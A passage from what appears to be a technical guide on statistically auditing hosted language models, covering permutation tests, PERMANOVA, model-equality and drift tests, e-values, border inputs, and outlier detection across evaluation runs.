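If the auditor pools all eight outputs and shuffles the labels freely, there are 70 possible arrangements. In 34 of them, one condition gets more of the second prompt's high outputs than the other, which makes the energy distance very large. In total, 38 of the 70 arrangements have an energy distance at least as large as the observed one, so p = 0.54.

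The auditor should instead shuffle the labels separately within each prompt and average the prompts' energy distances. There are 6 × 6 = 36 arrangements, and four reach the average of 5 found with the true labels, so p = 0.11. If a third prompt showed the same pattern, p would be 0.04.

Free shuffling can also cause false alarms. If one condition received more chemistry questions than the other, its answers will differ even when the condition has no effect. Shuffling within prompts preserves that imbalance in every arrangement, so the imbalance alone can't make the observed result look unusual.

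Gao and colleagues compare only answers to the same prompt, but they shuffle labels across prompts in their permutation procedure. Shuffling across prompts is valid in their set-up because they also draw the prompts at random for each condition. An auditor who uses a fixed list of prompts in both conditions should shuffle labels within each prompt.

Some audits have only one output per prompt and condition, for example because the model uses greedy decoding. Swapping the two labels for a prompt then leaves that prompt's distance unchanged, so a permutation test can't use the average of these distances. The auditor can still swap labels within prompts but has to calculate the energy distance over all the outputs together. This tests whether the condition shifts the answers in a consistent way, not whether any answer changed.

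### Several conditions at once

For three or more templates or dates, an auditor can use PERMANOVA, short for permutational multivariate analysis of variance. It divides the variation among outputs into parts between and within conditions, using only pairwise distances. For N outputs in k conditions:

- SS_total is the sum of the squared distances over all pairs, divided by N.
- SS_within is the sum of the squared distances over the pairs in each condition, divided by the number of outputs in that condition, then added up over conditions.
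- SS_between is SS_total − SS_within.

The two results are

F = (SS_between/(k − 1)) / (SS_within/(N − k))

R² = SS_between/SS_total

For {0, 1} and {3, 4}, the six squared distances add up to 40, so SS_total is 40/4 = 10. SS_within is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, which leaves 9 between the conditions. F is 9/(1/2) = 18, and R² is 9/10 = 0.9, so the condition accounts for 90% of the variation. The p-value again comes from shuffling the labels.

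*Two-Faced Social Agents* (Suresh, 2025) used PERMANOVA to test whether a persona affects how a model explains its mathematics. Each of three models answered 28 questions from the SAT, a US college entrance exam, while playing 15 students of low, middle or high socioeconomic status. Each student answered under three levels of stress, giving 1,260 answers per model. Suresh then compared the embeddings of the correct explanations by status.

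| Model | R² | p |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.0004 | 1.000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0020 | 0.120 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0043 | < 0.001 |

Suresh concludes that GPT-5 completely abandoned its personas, but a p-value of 1.000 is suspicious. Random labels give an average R² of (k − 1)/(N − 1), or 2/1,259 = 0.0016, four times GPT-5's value. Shuffling labels without regard to the question could explain the p-value. Every student answered every question, so differences between questions canceled out under the true labels, but a free shuffle would give some groups more of certain questions, raising R². Suresh describes shuffling the labels 999 times and mentions no restriction by question. The test may therefore have missed a real effect on GPT-5's explanations.

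Claude's small p-value has a different problem, which is that a free shuffle treats answers as independent even though each student gave up to 84 of them. A few students' hobbies or home towns could therefore have produced the difference between groups. Shuffling status among the 15 students, with each student's answers kept together, would have addressed both problems.

PERMANOVA can also confuse a shift in location with a difference in spread. Suppose two conditions have the same average output, but one has 10 outputs with a variance of 9 and the other has 90 outputs with a variance of 1. The top of the F ratio then averages

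(90 × 9 + 10 × 1)/100 = 8.2

and the bottom averages

(9 × 9 + 89 × 1)/98 = 1.7

Their ratio is about 4.7 instead of 1. If each output is a single normally distributed number, the test would report a difference at the 5% level roughly a third of the time, even though the averages are equal. If the larger group varied more, the ratio would be about 0.2 and the test would miss real shifts.

With 50 outputs in each condition, the top and bottom both average 5, so the auditor can largely avoid the problem by collecting the same number of outputs in each condition. Testing spread separately also helps. To do this, the auditor measures how far each output is from the center of its own condition and compares those distances between conditions.

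### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues developed their test to check whether a company that hosts an open model is serving the model it claims to. They compare samples from the service with samples from the published weights, using MMD with a simple string kernel that counts the positions at which two answers have the same token.

This kernel can't detect every difference. Suppose a model writes either "Dear" with "Regards" or "Hi" with "Cheers", each half the time. After a change, it writes either "Dear" with "Cheers" or "Hi" with "Regards", again each half the time. Every word is as common in its position as before, so the MMD is 0, although the old and new letters never match.

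An exact-match kernel, which counts only identical answers, has no such blind spot and could detect any difference with enough samples. In practice, long answers rarely repeat exactly, so it needs far too many. The researchers measured the power of both kernels, meaning the chance of detecting a real change, with 25 prompts taken from Wikipedia, an average of 10 answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate. These are the results for Llama 3 (8B):

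| Change to the model | String kernel | Exact-match kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text) | 100% | 4% |
| 4-bit weights | 93% | 5% |
| 8-bit weights | 79% | 4% |

The string kernel's median power was 77.4% across five models and all the changes tested, but it was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints from nine companies, each serving one of four Llama models. An endpoint failed only if its output differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference versions. Eleven failed, and each test cost less than a dollar. The services have had two years to change, so the count is now mainly of historical interest.

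An endpoint that passes the test may still perform worse than the full-precision model, because it could pass by matching the model with either 32-bit or 16-bit weights. Llama 3.1 (8B) scored 67% on HumanEval with 32-bit weights and 39% with 16-bit weights, a surprisingly large gap.

A failure doesn't show that the weights differ either, because a difference in the rendered prompt could also cause it. Gao and colleagues compared the prompt lengths the services reported with their own and found that the services weren't using Llama 3.1's dated template, so they removed the date from the reference prompts. Without that check, they could have mistaken a missing date line for an altered model. Together AI, one of the companies, had switched to the dated template by October, so the same comparison could have given a different result a few months later.

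Even a missing space can make a service fail a test that compares whole outputs. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) found a service that left out the space at the start of each answer. This shifted every character by one position, and the string-kernel test rejected the service in every trial. After they restored the space, the rejection rate fell to 21%.

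Their own test needs only one answer per prompt from the service, plus 100 answers from a local copy of the model. It scores each answer by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then finds where the service's answer falls among the local ones. If the models match, the service's answer is equally likely to fall at any position, so answers clustering at one end across prompts indicate a difference.

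With 100 calls to the service, the rank test had more power than the string-kernel test in most settings, although neither reliably detected 8-bit versions of Gemma 2 or Mistral. The comparison also reflects the tests' different designs, since the rank test used 100 prompts and 10,000 local answers, while the string-kernel test used ten prompts with ten answers each.

### Testing for a shift in meaning

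Rauba and colleagues propose distribution-based perturbation analysis to detect changes in meaning. The auditor collects k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one, and converts them all to embeddings. The auditor then calculates one set of cosine similarities between pairs of original answers and another between original answers and answers to the changed prompt. The test statistic is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which is 0 when their distributions are identical and has a fixed maximum. A permutation test gives the p-value.

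In their main experiment, the researchers put an instruction to act in one of eight roles before a health question. They expected four medical roles, such as doctor and nurse, to leave the answers unchanged, and four others, such as comedian and child, to change them. No medical role produced a significant shift in GPT-4 or GPT-3.5, while two of the other roles did in GPT-4 and three did in GPT-3.5. This pattern did not hold in several smaller models. In Gemma 2 (9B), three medical roles produced a significant shift and none of the others did.

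Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust, but Llama 3.1 (8B) gave the same counts as GPT-3.5. The significance levels also appear to omit the correction for multiple tests that the paper recommends. With eight roles, that correction would lower the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.006, and at least two of GPT-3.5's three results might no longer be significant.

The choice of measure had a large effect on which roles were significant. The researchers repeated the role experiment with other ways of comparing the distributions and with other embedding models:

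| Analysis | Medical roles with a significant shift | Other roles with a significant shift |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Wasserstein distance | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Energy distance | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Ada embeddings | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Jasper, Stella or Kalm embeddings | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

The medical roles therefore probably changed the answers a little, but the standard version of the test wasn't sensitive enough to detect the change. The sizes of the shifts were more consistent than the p-values. The energy distance, based on cosine similarity, was 0.01 for the medical roles, 0.11 for comedian and 0.14 for child. An auditor should therefore report the size of a shift as well as its p-value.

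Prompt length mattered too. When prompts reached 800 or 900 tokens, none of the eight roles produced a significant shift. A template change that appears harmless in long prompts may still affect short ones.

Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that the test detects only differences that appear in the chosen similarity measure. If an embedding model places "take 5 mg" and "take 50 mg" at nearly the same position, the test will probably miss a change from one to the other.

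The test can also miss changes because it ignores the similarities among the changed answers. Suppose a model gives each of three equally different answers a third of the time, and a new prompt makes it always give the first. Two original answers match with probability 1/3, and so do an original and a changed answer. Both sets of similarities have the same distribution, so the test can't detect the loss of variety. Energy distance can detect it, since it equals 2 × 2/3 − 2/3 − 0 = 2/3 if matching answers have a distance of 0 and others a distance of 1. Running the test with the new prompt as the original would also reveal the change.

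### Choosing a test and reading a null result

If the auditor is worried about a specific feature, such as refusals or length, testing that feature is usually the most powerful approach and the easiest to explain. A string kernel is useful for detecting any change in wording, including one caused by different model weights. For changes in meaning, energy distance between embeddings uses more of the data than the test by Rauba and colleagues, although embeddings with hundreds of dimensions create other problems. PERMANOVA can compare several conditions if their sizes are equal, and the rank test is useful when one condition is an open model that the auditor can run cheaply.

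The auditor should choose the main test in advance and correct for any additional tests. Repeating a test every week requires a further correction.

A non-significant result means only that this test, with this representation and this many outputs, found no difference on these prompts. The two distributions may still differ. How much the result rules out depends on the test's power, which the auditor can measure by introducing known changes and checking how often the test detects them. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 10 answers per prompt, the string-kernel test detected 4-bit compression of Llama 3.1 (8B) every time but 8-bit compression only 8% of the time, barely above the false-alarm rate of 5%. For that model and those prompts, a non-significant result is strong evidence against a change as easy to detect as 4-bit compression, but almost no evidence against one as hard to detect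 as 8-bit compression.

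## Detecting changes in a served model over time

A hosted model's answers can differ between Monday and Friday for three main reasons. The prompt may contain a new date. The provider may have changed the model's weights or its settings, such as the system prompt or the default amount of reasoning. Or the requests may have run on different hardware or under a different load, which changes the rounding.

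### Separating the date from the service

If the auditor controls the date line, a crossed design separates the date from the other causes. On both days, the auditor sends the same questions once with Monday's date and once with the current date. On Monday the two prompts are identical, so comparing them gives the noise floor. As a control, the auditor also runs the pinned prompt on a copy of an open-weight model, on the team's own server with fixed software and batch-invariant kernels. These are invented flip rates:

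| Comparison | What can differ | Answers that flip |
|---|---|---|
| Service on Monday, pinned and current date | nothing deliberate | 4% |
| Service with pinned date, Monday and Friday | weights, settings, load, hardware | 11% |
| Service on Friday, pinned and current date | date | 5% |
| Local copy with pinned date, Monday and Friday | the team's own software | 0% |

In this example the service changed during the week, and the date had little or no effect. The local copy shows that the team's harness and scorer didn't cause the difference.

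The 11% could still come from new weights or settings, or from load or hardware. Load varies within a day, while an update usually lasts, so repeating the pinned run at several hours on both days helps to distinguish the two. It also gives a more realistic noise floor than two runs a few minutes apart. If the service hosts the same open model as the local copy, the auditor can vary the batch size and precision on the copy and count how many answers change. If no setting changes more than 5% of answers, load is an unlikely explanation for the 11%. A permanent move to new hardware would look much like an update, and the auditor may have to ask the provider which occurred.

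When the provider inserts the current date into the prompt, the auditor can't rerun the prompt on a later day with the original date, so the effect of the date is confounded with any change to the model between days. Comparing outputs from the hours just before and after midnight helps with changes that appear from one day to the next. A longer series also helps because a date effect should change some answers every midnight, while an update should cause one lasting shift. However, an update released at midnight looks like a date effect at first, and a model that responds to the month could show a lasting shift on the first of the month without an update.

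### Faults reported by providers

Serving faults can change outputs while the model's name and weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From 5 August, the company's system sent 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. A routine change in load balancing later raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had many bad answers and others had none.
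- A configuration error on 25 August occasionally gave high probabilities to very unlikely tokens, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.
- A compiler bug sometimes removed the most probable token from consideration, but only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also came and went depending on whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's evaluations missed these faults, partly because the model often recovered from isolated mistakes. The first fault would have been hard to detect with a benchmark anyway. If 0.8% of requests went to the wrong server and all of them produced wrong answers, accuracy would fall by at most 0.8 points, which is less than the 1.4-point standard error of a 1,000-question test at 70% accuracy. A test for one specific symptom can be far more sensitive, and Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters before deploying changes.

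*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team investigated similar complaints about its coding tool. The team found no single large fault, but some older hardware performed slightly worse, and a sampling bug made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. The team also compared the raw tokens reaching the model across several months of software versions and found a hidden change of prompt format, two extra newlines around the description of the available tools. It concluded that the newlines didn't affect performance.

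In 2026, Anthropic traced another set of complaints to changed settings. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code, its coding tool:

| Change | Started | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March | 7 April |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
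| System prompt line limiting the length of replies | 16 April | 20 April |

The length limit passed several weeks of internal testing, but one evaluation in a broader set later showed a 3% drop. None of the three changes affected the API that developers call directly, so an auditor who monitored only the API would have missed them. The evaluation has to run through the same product and version that people use. InfoQ (2026) notes that Anthropic's own staff were using different builds from the public.

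Users' logs can provide independent evidence. Stella Laurenzo analyzed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls and found that the model had shifted from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ reports that her findings fit the symptoms closely, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm all of them. Users can tell from such logs that behavior changed, but they can't separate the effects of three overlapping changes as well as Anthropic could by removing lines from the prompt one at a time.

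### Daily and weekly cycles

Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Rounding can still vary with load, and load follows people's working hours, so outputs could have daily or weekly cycles.

In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) looked for regular cycles in performance by sending one physics question to a fixed version of GPT-4o ten times every three hours from August to October 2025. The average score was 0.632 out of 1, with no upward or downward trend. They used Fourier analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles of different lengths. Six cycles with lengths between 8.6 hours and 7.3 days were statistically significant and together accounted for 20.3% of the variance.

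The six significant cycle lengths are weak evidence of real cycles. The analysis tested about 88 cycle lengths, each at the 5% level, so chance alone would produce four or five significant results. None of the six was a 24-hour cycle. The researchers suggest this is because the daily pattern differs between days of the week.

Sampling noise can also explain nearly all the variation. Single scores had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of 0.260²/10, or 0.0068, even if the service never changed. The six cycles have a combined power of 0.00139, and if that is 20.3% of the total, the observed variance was 0.0069. The study also had no locally hosted model as a control. Spreading data collection evenly over a full week, as the researchers advise, is still a reasonable precaution if it takes little extra effort.

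### The problem with testing every day

An auditor who watches a service for changes has to test it repeatedly. Suppose the auditor compares the service with a baseline every day at the 5% level. Even if nothing changes, the probability of at least one false alarm in 30 independent tests is

1 − 0.95³⁰ = 0.79

One way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. For 30 daily tests, a threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.05/30, or about 0.0017. The auditor has to choose the number of tests in advance, and a small change in the model may never produce a p-value that low on any single day.

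Fisher's method combines the p-values from k independent tests by calculating −2 × Σ ln(p) and comparing the result with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. Ten daily tests with p = 0.2 each give a statistic of 32.2 and a combined p-value of about 0.04, although no single day was unusual. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) describes both methods for combining tests on features of a model's text, such as its tone and range of vocabulary. But an auditor who recalculates Fisher's p-value every day and stops as soon as it falls below 0.05 will again raise too many false alarms.

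E-values allow the auditor to check every day. An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true, so under the null it has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20. If each day's e-value still averages at most 1 under the null given everything that happened earlier, the auditor can multiply the daily e-values together, and the running product also has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. In the same way, a gambler who starts with $1 and bets at fair odds has at most a 5% chance of ever holding $20.

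One formula that turns a p-value into an e-value is e = 1/(2√p). It averages exactly 1 when p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Here are five invented days:

| Day | p-value | e-value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 1.25 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 5.00 | 9.77 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 2.50 | 24.41 |

The product passes 20 on day 5, which triggers an alarm. Daily testing at the 5% level would have triggered one on day 3, but it also produces more false alarms.

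Long periods without a change delay detection further. With this formula, the product typically shrinks by about 18% a day when nothing changes. After 30 such days it is near 0.003, and a real change would have to multiply it by more than 6,000 to raise an alarm. The auditor can restart the product each month, but each month then has its own 5% risk of a false alarm.

### Stability Monitor

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a service called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 requests from a fixed set of prompts, each involving only a few tokens, and converts the responses to embeddings, which form a fingerprint. It compares this fingerprint with a baseline by summing the energy distances across prompts, and gets a p-value by shuffling the responses within each prompt. It then uses e-value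 methods to combine the p-values so far. When the evidence passes a threshold, it records a change and makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline.

The researchers tested it on a model they hosted themselves, taking a fingerprint every hour and changing one thing at a time:

| Change | Example | Fingerprints until detection |
|---|---|---|
| Model family | Qwen to Llama | 1 |
| Model version | Qwen2.5 (0.5B) to Qwen3 (0.6B) | 1 |
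| Server software | vLLM to Transformers | 1 |
| Numerical precision | 16-bit to 8-bit weights in Qwen2.5 (14B) | 1 |
| Temperature | 0.7 to 0.6 | 18 |

At one fingerprint every four hours, 18 fingerprints would take three days. The system recorded exactly one change for each intervention, but it took only a few fingerprints before each change, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often it would raise false alarms over several months.

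The shared baseline could also cause false alarms. If the baseline happens to contain unusual responses, every later fingerprint will tend to differ from it, so the p-values aren't independent and multiplying their e-values no longer guarantees the 5% limit. Comparing each new fingerprint with all the earlier ones pooled would largely avoid this.

In November 2025, the researchers monitored several companies serving the same open model, Kimi K2. Their system detected no changes at the endpoint run by the model's developer, Moonshot, but flagged a change with nearly every fingerprint from DeepInfra. In a two-day comparison, each provider's fingerprints resembled one another more than they resembled any competitor's, so the researchers could identify which company was serving the model. The best outside confirmation came in December, when the system flagged a change at another provider, Parasail,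 and the company confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed.

DeepInfra probably didn't replace its model every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that providers may spread requests over different hardware and batch sizes, which makes it hard to distinguish a changed endpoint from one that is "always somewhat unstable". The 800 responses in a fingerprint also share the conditions of one particular hour, so the permutation test can flag ordinary variation between hours as a change. The auditor can instead check whether a new fingerprint differs from earlier ones by more than that endpoint's fingerprints usually differ from each other.

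Three of the four researchers work at Project VAIL, which runs Stability Monitor, so an independent test of its false-alarm rate would be valuable.

### Inputs with two nearly tied tokens

A cheaper method uses prompts to which a model could almost equally well reply with either of two tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, call these border inputs. If the raw scores of the top two tokens differ by δ and no other token matters, the first token's probability is

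p = 1/(1 + e^(−δ/T))

Suppose two tokens have exactly the same score and a tiny update to the model raises one score by 0.01. At temperature 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%. At temperature 0.001, it rises from 50% to more than 99.99%. If one token had been ahead by 1 before the update, the model would choose it almost every time at the low temperature both before and after, so the auditor would see no change.

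To find such inputs, the auditor sends very short random prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps those that produce more than one reply. If a prompt produces two tokens with equal probability, both will appear within three tries with probability 3/4. Low-precision number formats and varying batches create many ties in practice, although exact ties should almost never occur in theory. On most services, the researchers found a usable input within 1,500 requests.

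They then recorded 50 replies to each of five inputs as a reference. Each later check takes three replies per input, or 15 requests, compared with 800 for a Stability Monitor fingerprint. After a change, a border input usually returns the same token every time. Without a change, a border input still returns the same token in all three tries about a quarter of the time, but the probability that all five inputs do so is only (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. With hourly checks, that would still produce about nine false alarms a year, so a monitor that uses this rule should wait for the change to persist.

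Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on nine open models, which they altered by fine-tuning, deleting weights or adding noise to them. With hourly checks costing the equivalent of $2.20 a year, it separated changed from unchanged models with an AUROC of 0.90. The string-kernel test by Gao and colleagues reached 0.61 at that cost and needed $67 a year to reach 0.88. Chauvin and colleagues' method still reached 0.87 when the only change was one fine-tuning step.

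The researchers also looked for border inputs on 131 live endpoints covering 78 models and found at least one on 78% of the endpoints. In an earlier run, they checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a 14-billion-parameter model. The researchers counted only shifts with at least four days on each side, so they would have missed a brief serving fault.

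Border inputs are specific to a model. An input that worked for one model was barely more likely than any other to work for a different model (odds ratio 1.07), but it was more likely to work for the same model at another provider (odds ratio 2.40). Leshin and colleagues, whose own prompts stay the same, point out that the auditor may therefore have to find new border inputs after each change. The new inputs also need a new reference, so the auditor can't compare the service before the first change with the service after the second.

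If the provider inserts the date into the prompt, the change of date at midnight could also break a tie. Chauvin and colleagues excluded endpoints that counted a one-letter prompt as more than ten tokens, which probably removed most of those with a hidden date. They also limited the study to cheap endpoints. The method needs a temperature near 0 and a visible first token, so it doesn't suit GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't let users set the temperature.

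A positive result shows only that something changed. These inputs are designed to detect changes too small to matter to most users, and a different server load might be enough to produce a positive result. The auditor still has to test the model on ordinary questions to find out whether its answers have become worse.

### The 2023 study of ChatGPT

Detecting a change and interpreting it are separate problems. For example, in 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou found large differences between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on several tasks. Many readers took this as proof that GPT-4 had become less capable.

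One task asked whether a number was prime, and the first version of the study tested only primes. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, an article in the newsletter AI Snake Oil (now AI as Normal Technology), pointed out that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". On a test containing only primes, the March version would therefore get nearly full marks and the June version nearly none, even if neither could tell primes from composites. GPT-3.5 changed in the opposite direction, from mostly "composite" to mostly "prime".

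A later version of the study reports that GPT-4's accuracy at distinguishing primes from composites fell from 84% to 51%. It attributes part of the fall to the June model being less likely to reason step by step when asked. The fall mattered to anyone using the same prompt, but it doesn't show that the model had lost the ability to identify primes.

BestHub's *Why Did GPT-4’s Performance Plummet Between March and June 2023?* reports that the study also found a fall in the share of GPT-4's code that could run directly, from 52% to 10%. Extra formatting marks can stop a correct program from running, so rescoring the same outputs with those marks removed would show how much of the fall they caused.

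## Finding unusual runs when the cause is unknown

Suppose a team has run the same 1,000-question evaluation 40 times over several months and summarised each run as a list of features, such as the average answer length, the refusal rate and the share of answers the harness couldn't read. A few runs may have gone wrong, but nobody knows which ones or why. The auditor can't yet use permutation tests to compare two conditions, because those tests require condition labels to shuffle. The auditor first has to find the runs that differ from the others and then look for a cause.

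### Unusual combinations of features

Checking one feature at a time can miss an unusual run. Suppose answer length and the number of sentences per answer have a correlation of 0.9 across runs. In one run, the answers are 1.5 standard deviations longer than average but have 1.5 standard deviations fewer sentences. Neither value is unusual on its own, since about 13% of normal runs are at least that far from the average on a given feature. But the combination is very unusual, because runs with longer answers almost always have more sentences per answer. The model may have stopped writing full stops, for example.

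Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account. Its square is

d² = (x − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − m)

Here x is the run's list of features, m is the average list over all runs, and S is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. For two features measured in standard deviations from their averages, z₁ and z₂, with correlation r, the formula becomes

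d² = (z₁² − 2r·z₁z₂ + z₂²)/(1 − r²)

The odd run has d² = 8.55/0.19 = 45. A run 1.5 standard deviations above average on both features is just as far from the average on each, but its d² is only 0.45/0.19 = 2.4.

If the features jointly follow a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, d² has a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per feature. Analysts often flag runs whose d² is above the 97.5th percentile of that distribution, which is 7.4 for two features. On average, one in 40 ordinary runs exceeds this cut-off, so a single run slightly above it is no cause for concern. To limit the chance of any false alarm among 40 runs to 5%, the auditor can raise the cut-off to about 13.4. A d² of 45 is still far above that.

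### Masking

In practice, the auditor has to estimate the average and covariance from the same 40 runs, including the faulty ones. The faulty runs pull the average toward themselves and inflate the variance, and both effects reduce their distances. If k of n runs have identical values, their squared distance can never exceed

(n − k)(n − 1)/(n × k)

no matter how far they are from the others. For one faulty run in 40, the limit is 38, which is high enough to detect. For five runs with the same fault, it is 6.8, below the 7.4 cut-off for two features, so none of the five would ever be flagged.

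Outliers can distort the estimates used to detect them so much that unusual runs look normal, which statisticians call masking. They can also make normal runs look unusual, which is called swamping. *Detection and treatment of outliers for multivariate robust loss reserving* (2022) describes both problems for insurance claims.

The remedy is to estimate the average and covariance from runs that are similar to one another. The minimum covariance determinant (MCD) method selects the h runs, at least half of the total, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures the volume of the cloud of runs, so the selected runs form the most compact group of that size. The auditor then measures every run's distance from that group.

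With 40 runs and h = 21, there are about 131 billion possible groups, too many to try. The usual algorithm, FastMCD, works as follows:

1. Draw a few runs at random, one more than the number of features, and calculate their average and covariance.
2. Measure the distance of all 40 runs from that average and keep the h nearest.
3. Recalculate the average and covariance from those h runs and repeat step 2 until the group stops changing. The determinant can't increase at any repetition.
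4. Start again from many other random draws and keep the group with the smallest determinant.

The random draws are small because a small draw is more likely to contain only sound runs. If five of the 40 runs are faulty, three random runs are all sound 66% of the time, but 21 random runs are all sound only 1.8% of the time.

*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) demonstrates masking on chemical measurements of 59 Italian wines of the same type. With two measurements per wine, ordinary Mahalanobis distances revealed three mild outliers and MCD distances revealed eight. Because of the outliers, the ordinary correlation between the two measurements was −0.37, while the MCD estimate was 0.10. With all 13 measurements, seven wines clearly stood out by MCD distance and none by ordinary distance.

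MCD can only be calculated with more than two runs per feature. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five, which would limit a team with 40 runs to seven features. Their own example, which uses 13 measurements of each wine, falls slightly short of this, with 4.5 wines per measurement.

Using only half the runs also makes the estimates noisy. With two features and no outliers, ordinary variance estimates need only 6% as much data to match the precision of MCD's. Software therefore usually recalculates the estimates from every run inside the cut-off, which raises the figure to 45.5%. Setting h to three-quarters of the runs makes the initial estimates more precise, but MCD then tolerates at most a quarter of the runs being faulty. Hubert and colleagues also warn that the chi-squared cut-off often flags too many observations, especially in small samples.

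The method treats the majority as normal, so if 25 of the 40 runs share a fault, the 15 sound ones look like outliers. The distances also can't show whether an outlier is an error.

### More features than runs

Suppose the team summarises each run by the average embedding of its answers, a list of 768 numbers, instead of by seven features. The formula for Mahalanobis distance needs the inverse of the covariance matrix. A covariance matrix estimated from 40 runs has no inverse here, because it has variance in at most 39 of the 768 directions.

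Some software substitutes a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variance. The resulting distances look reasonable but can't identify unusual runs, because every run gets the same squared distance, 39²/40, or about 38.0, as long as the 40 lists have no exact linear relationship. Each run is the only one that varies in some direction, so each looks like the most extreme outlier possible.

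Principal component analysis (PCA) is a common alternative. It finds the direction in which the runs vary most, then the direction of greatest variation at right angles to the first, and so on. The variance along each direction is an eigenvalue of the covariance matrix.

With so few runs, noise alone produces impressive components. Suppose the 768 features are independent noise with a variance of 1, so that every true eigenvalue is 1. When the number of features is comparable to the number of observations, the sample eigenvalues spread over an interval instead, as *Limits of spiked random matrices I* (2010) explains. For p features and n runs, the largest is near

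(1 + √(p/n))² = (1 + √19.2)² ≈ 29

An auditor could easily mistake a component with 29 times the expected variance for a hidden factor.

A real factor adds variance in one direction. PCA can detect that direction only if its true variance exceeds 1 + √(p/n), which is about 5.4 here. This threshold is known as the BBP transition after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, who discovered it. *High-Dimensional Data Analysis for Elliptically Symmetric Distributions* (2026) gives formulas for what happens on either side of it. For a true variance of λ above the threshold,

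largest sample eigenvalue ≈ λ × (1 + (p/n)/(λ − 1))

overlap ≈ (1 − (p/n)/(λ − 1)²) / (1 + (p/n)/(λ − 1))

The overlap is the squared cosine of the angle between the first component and the true direction. It is 1 if they match and 0 if they are at right angles. These are the results for 768 features and 40 runs:

| True variance in one direction | Largest sample eigenvalue | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
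| 3 | 29 | 0 |
| 10 | 31 | 0.24 |
| 30 | 50 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 119 | 0.84 |

A factor with a variance of 3 has no visible effect. A factor with a variance of 10 is technically detectable, but the first component still points mostly in the wrong direction. The formulas are exact only in the limit of many features and many runs, so they are approximate for 40 runs.

A fault that shifts k of n runs by a distance Δ adds (k/n)(1 − k/n)Δ² to the variance in the direction of the shift. To cross the threshold, a fault has to shift a single run by 13.4 standard deviations, five runs by 6.3, or 20 runs by 4.2. PCA is therefore better at finding a split between two large groups of runs than at finding a single bad run.

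### Distances between runs

Looking for the run farthest from the others has a similar problem. For two runs with independent features, the squared difference in each feature averages 2, so the squared distance averages 2 × 768 = 1,536. The typical distance is therefore √1,536 = 39.2, with a standard deviation of about 1. If a fault shifts one feature by 3 units, the squared distance rises by 9 on average, and

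√1,545 − √1,536 = 0.11

That is about a ninth of the ordinary variation between pairs of runs, so nobody would notice it.

Checking the features one by one doesn't solve the problem either, because the 40 runs have 40 × 768 = 30,720 values, and about 83 of them would be more than 3 standard deviations from the average by chance.

A fault that changes many features slightly can be much easier to find. Suppose the features are the lengths of the answers to the 1,000 questions, each with a variance of 1 between runs. In five of the 40 runs, a fault changes every length by 0.22 standard deviations, making some answers longer and others shorter so that the average stays the same. No single question would reveal the fault, but the shifts combine to a distance of 0.22 × √1,000, or about 7.0, just above the 6.8 that PCA needs with 1,000 features.

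### Effective dimensions of real embeddings

Real embeddings are an easier case than independent noise because their features are correlated. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) embedded 750 answers to each of 12 prompts that asked for a metaphor. The first two components held 25% to 41% of the variance, depending on the topic and the embedding model. It took 60 to 110 components to reach 90%, and the variance per component declined smoothly, with no obvious cutoff.

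One measure of the effective number of dimensions, the participation ratio, is

1/Σ(share of variance)²

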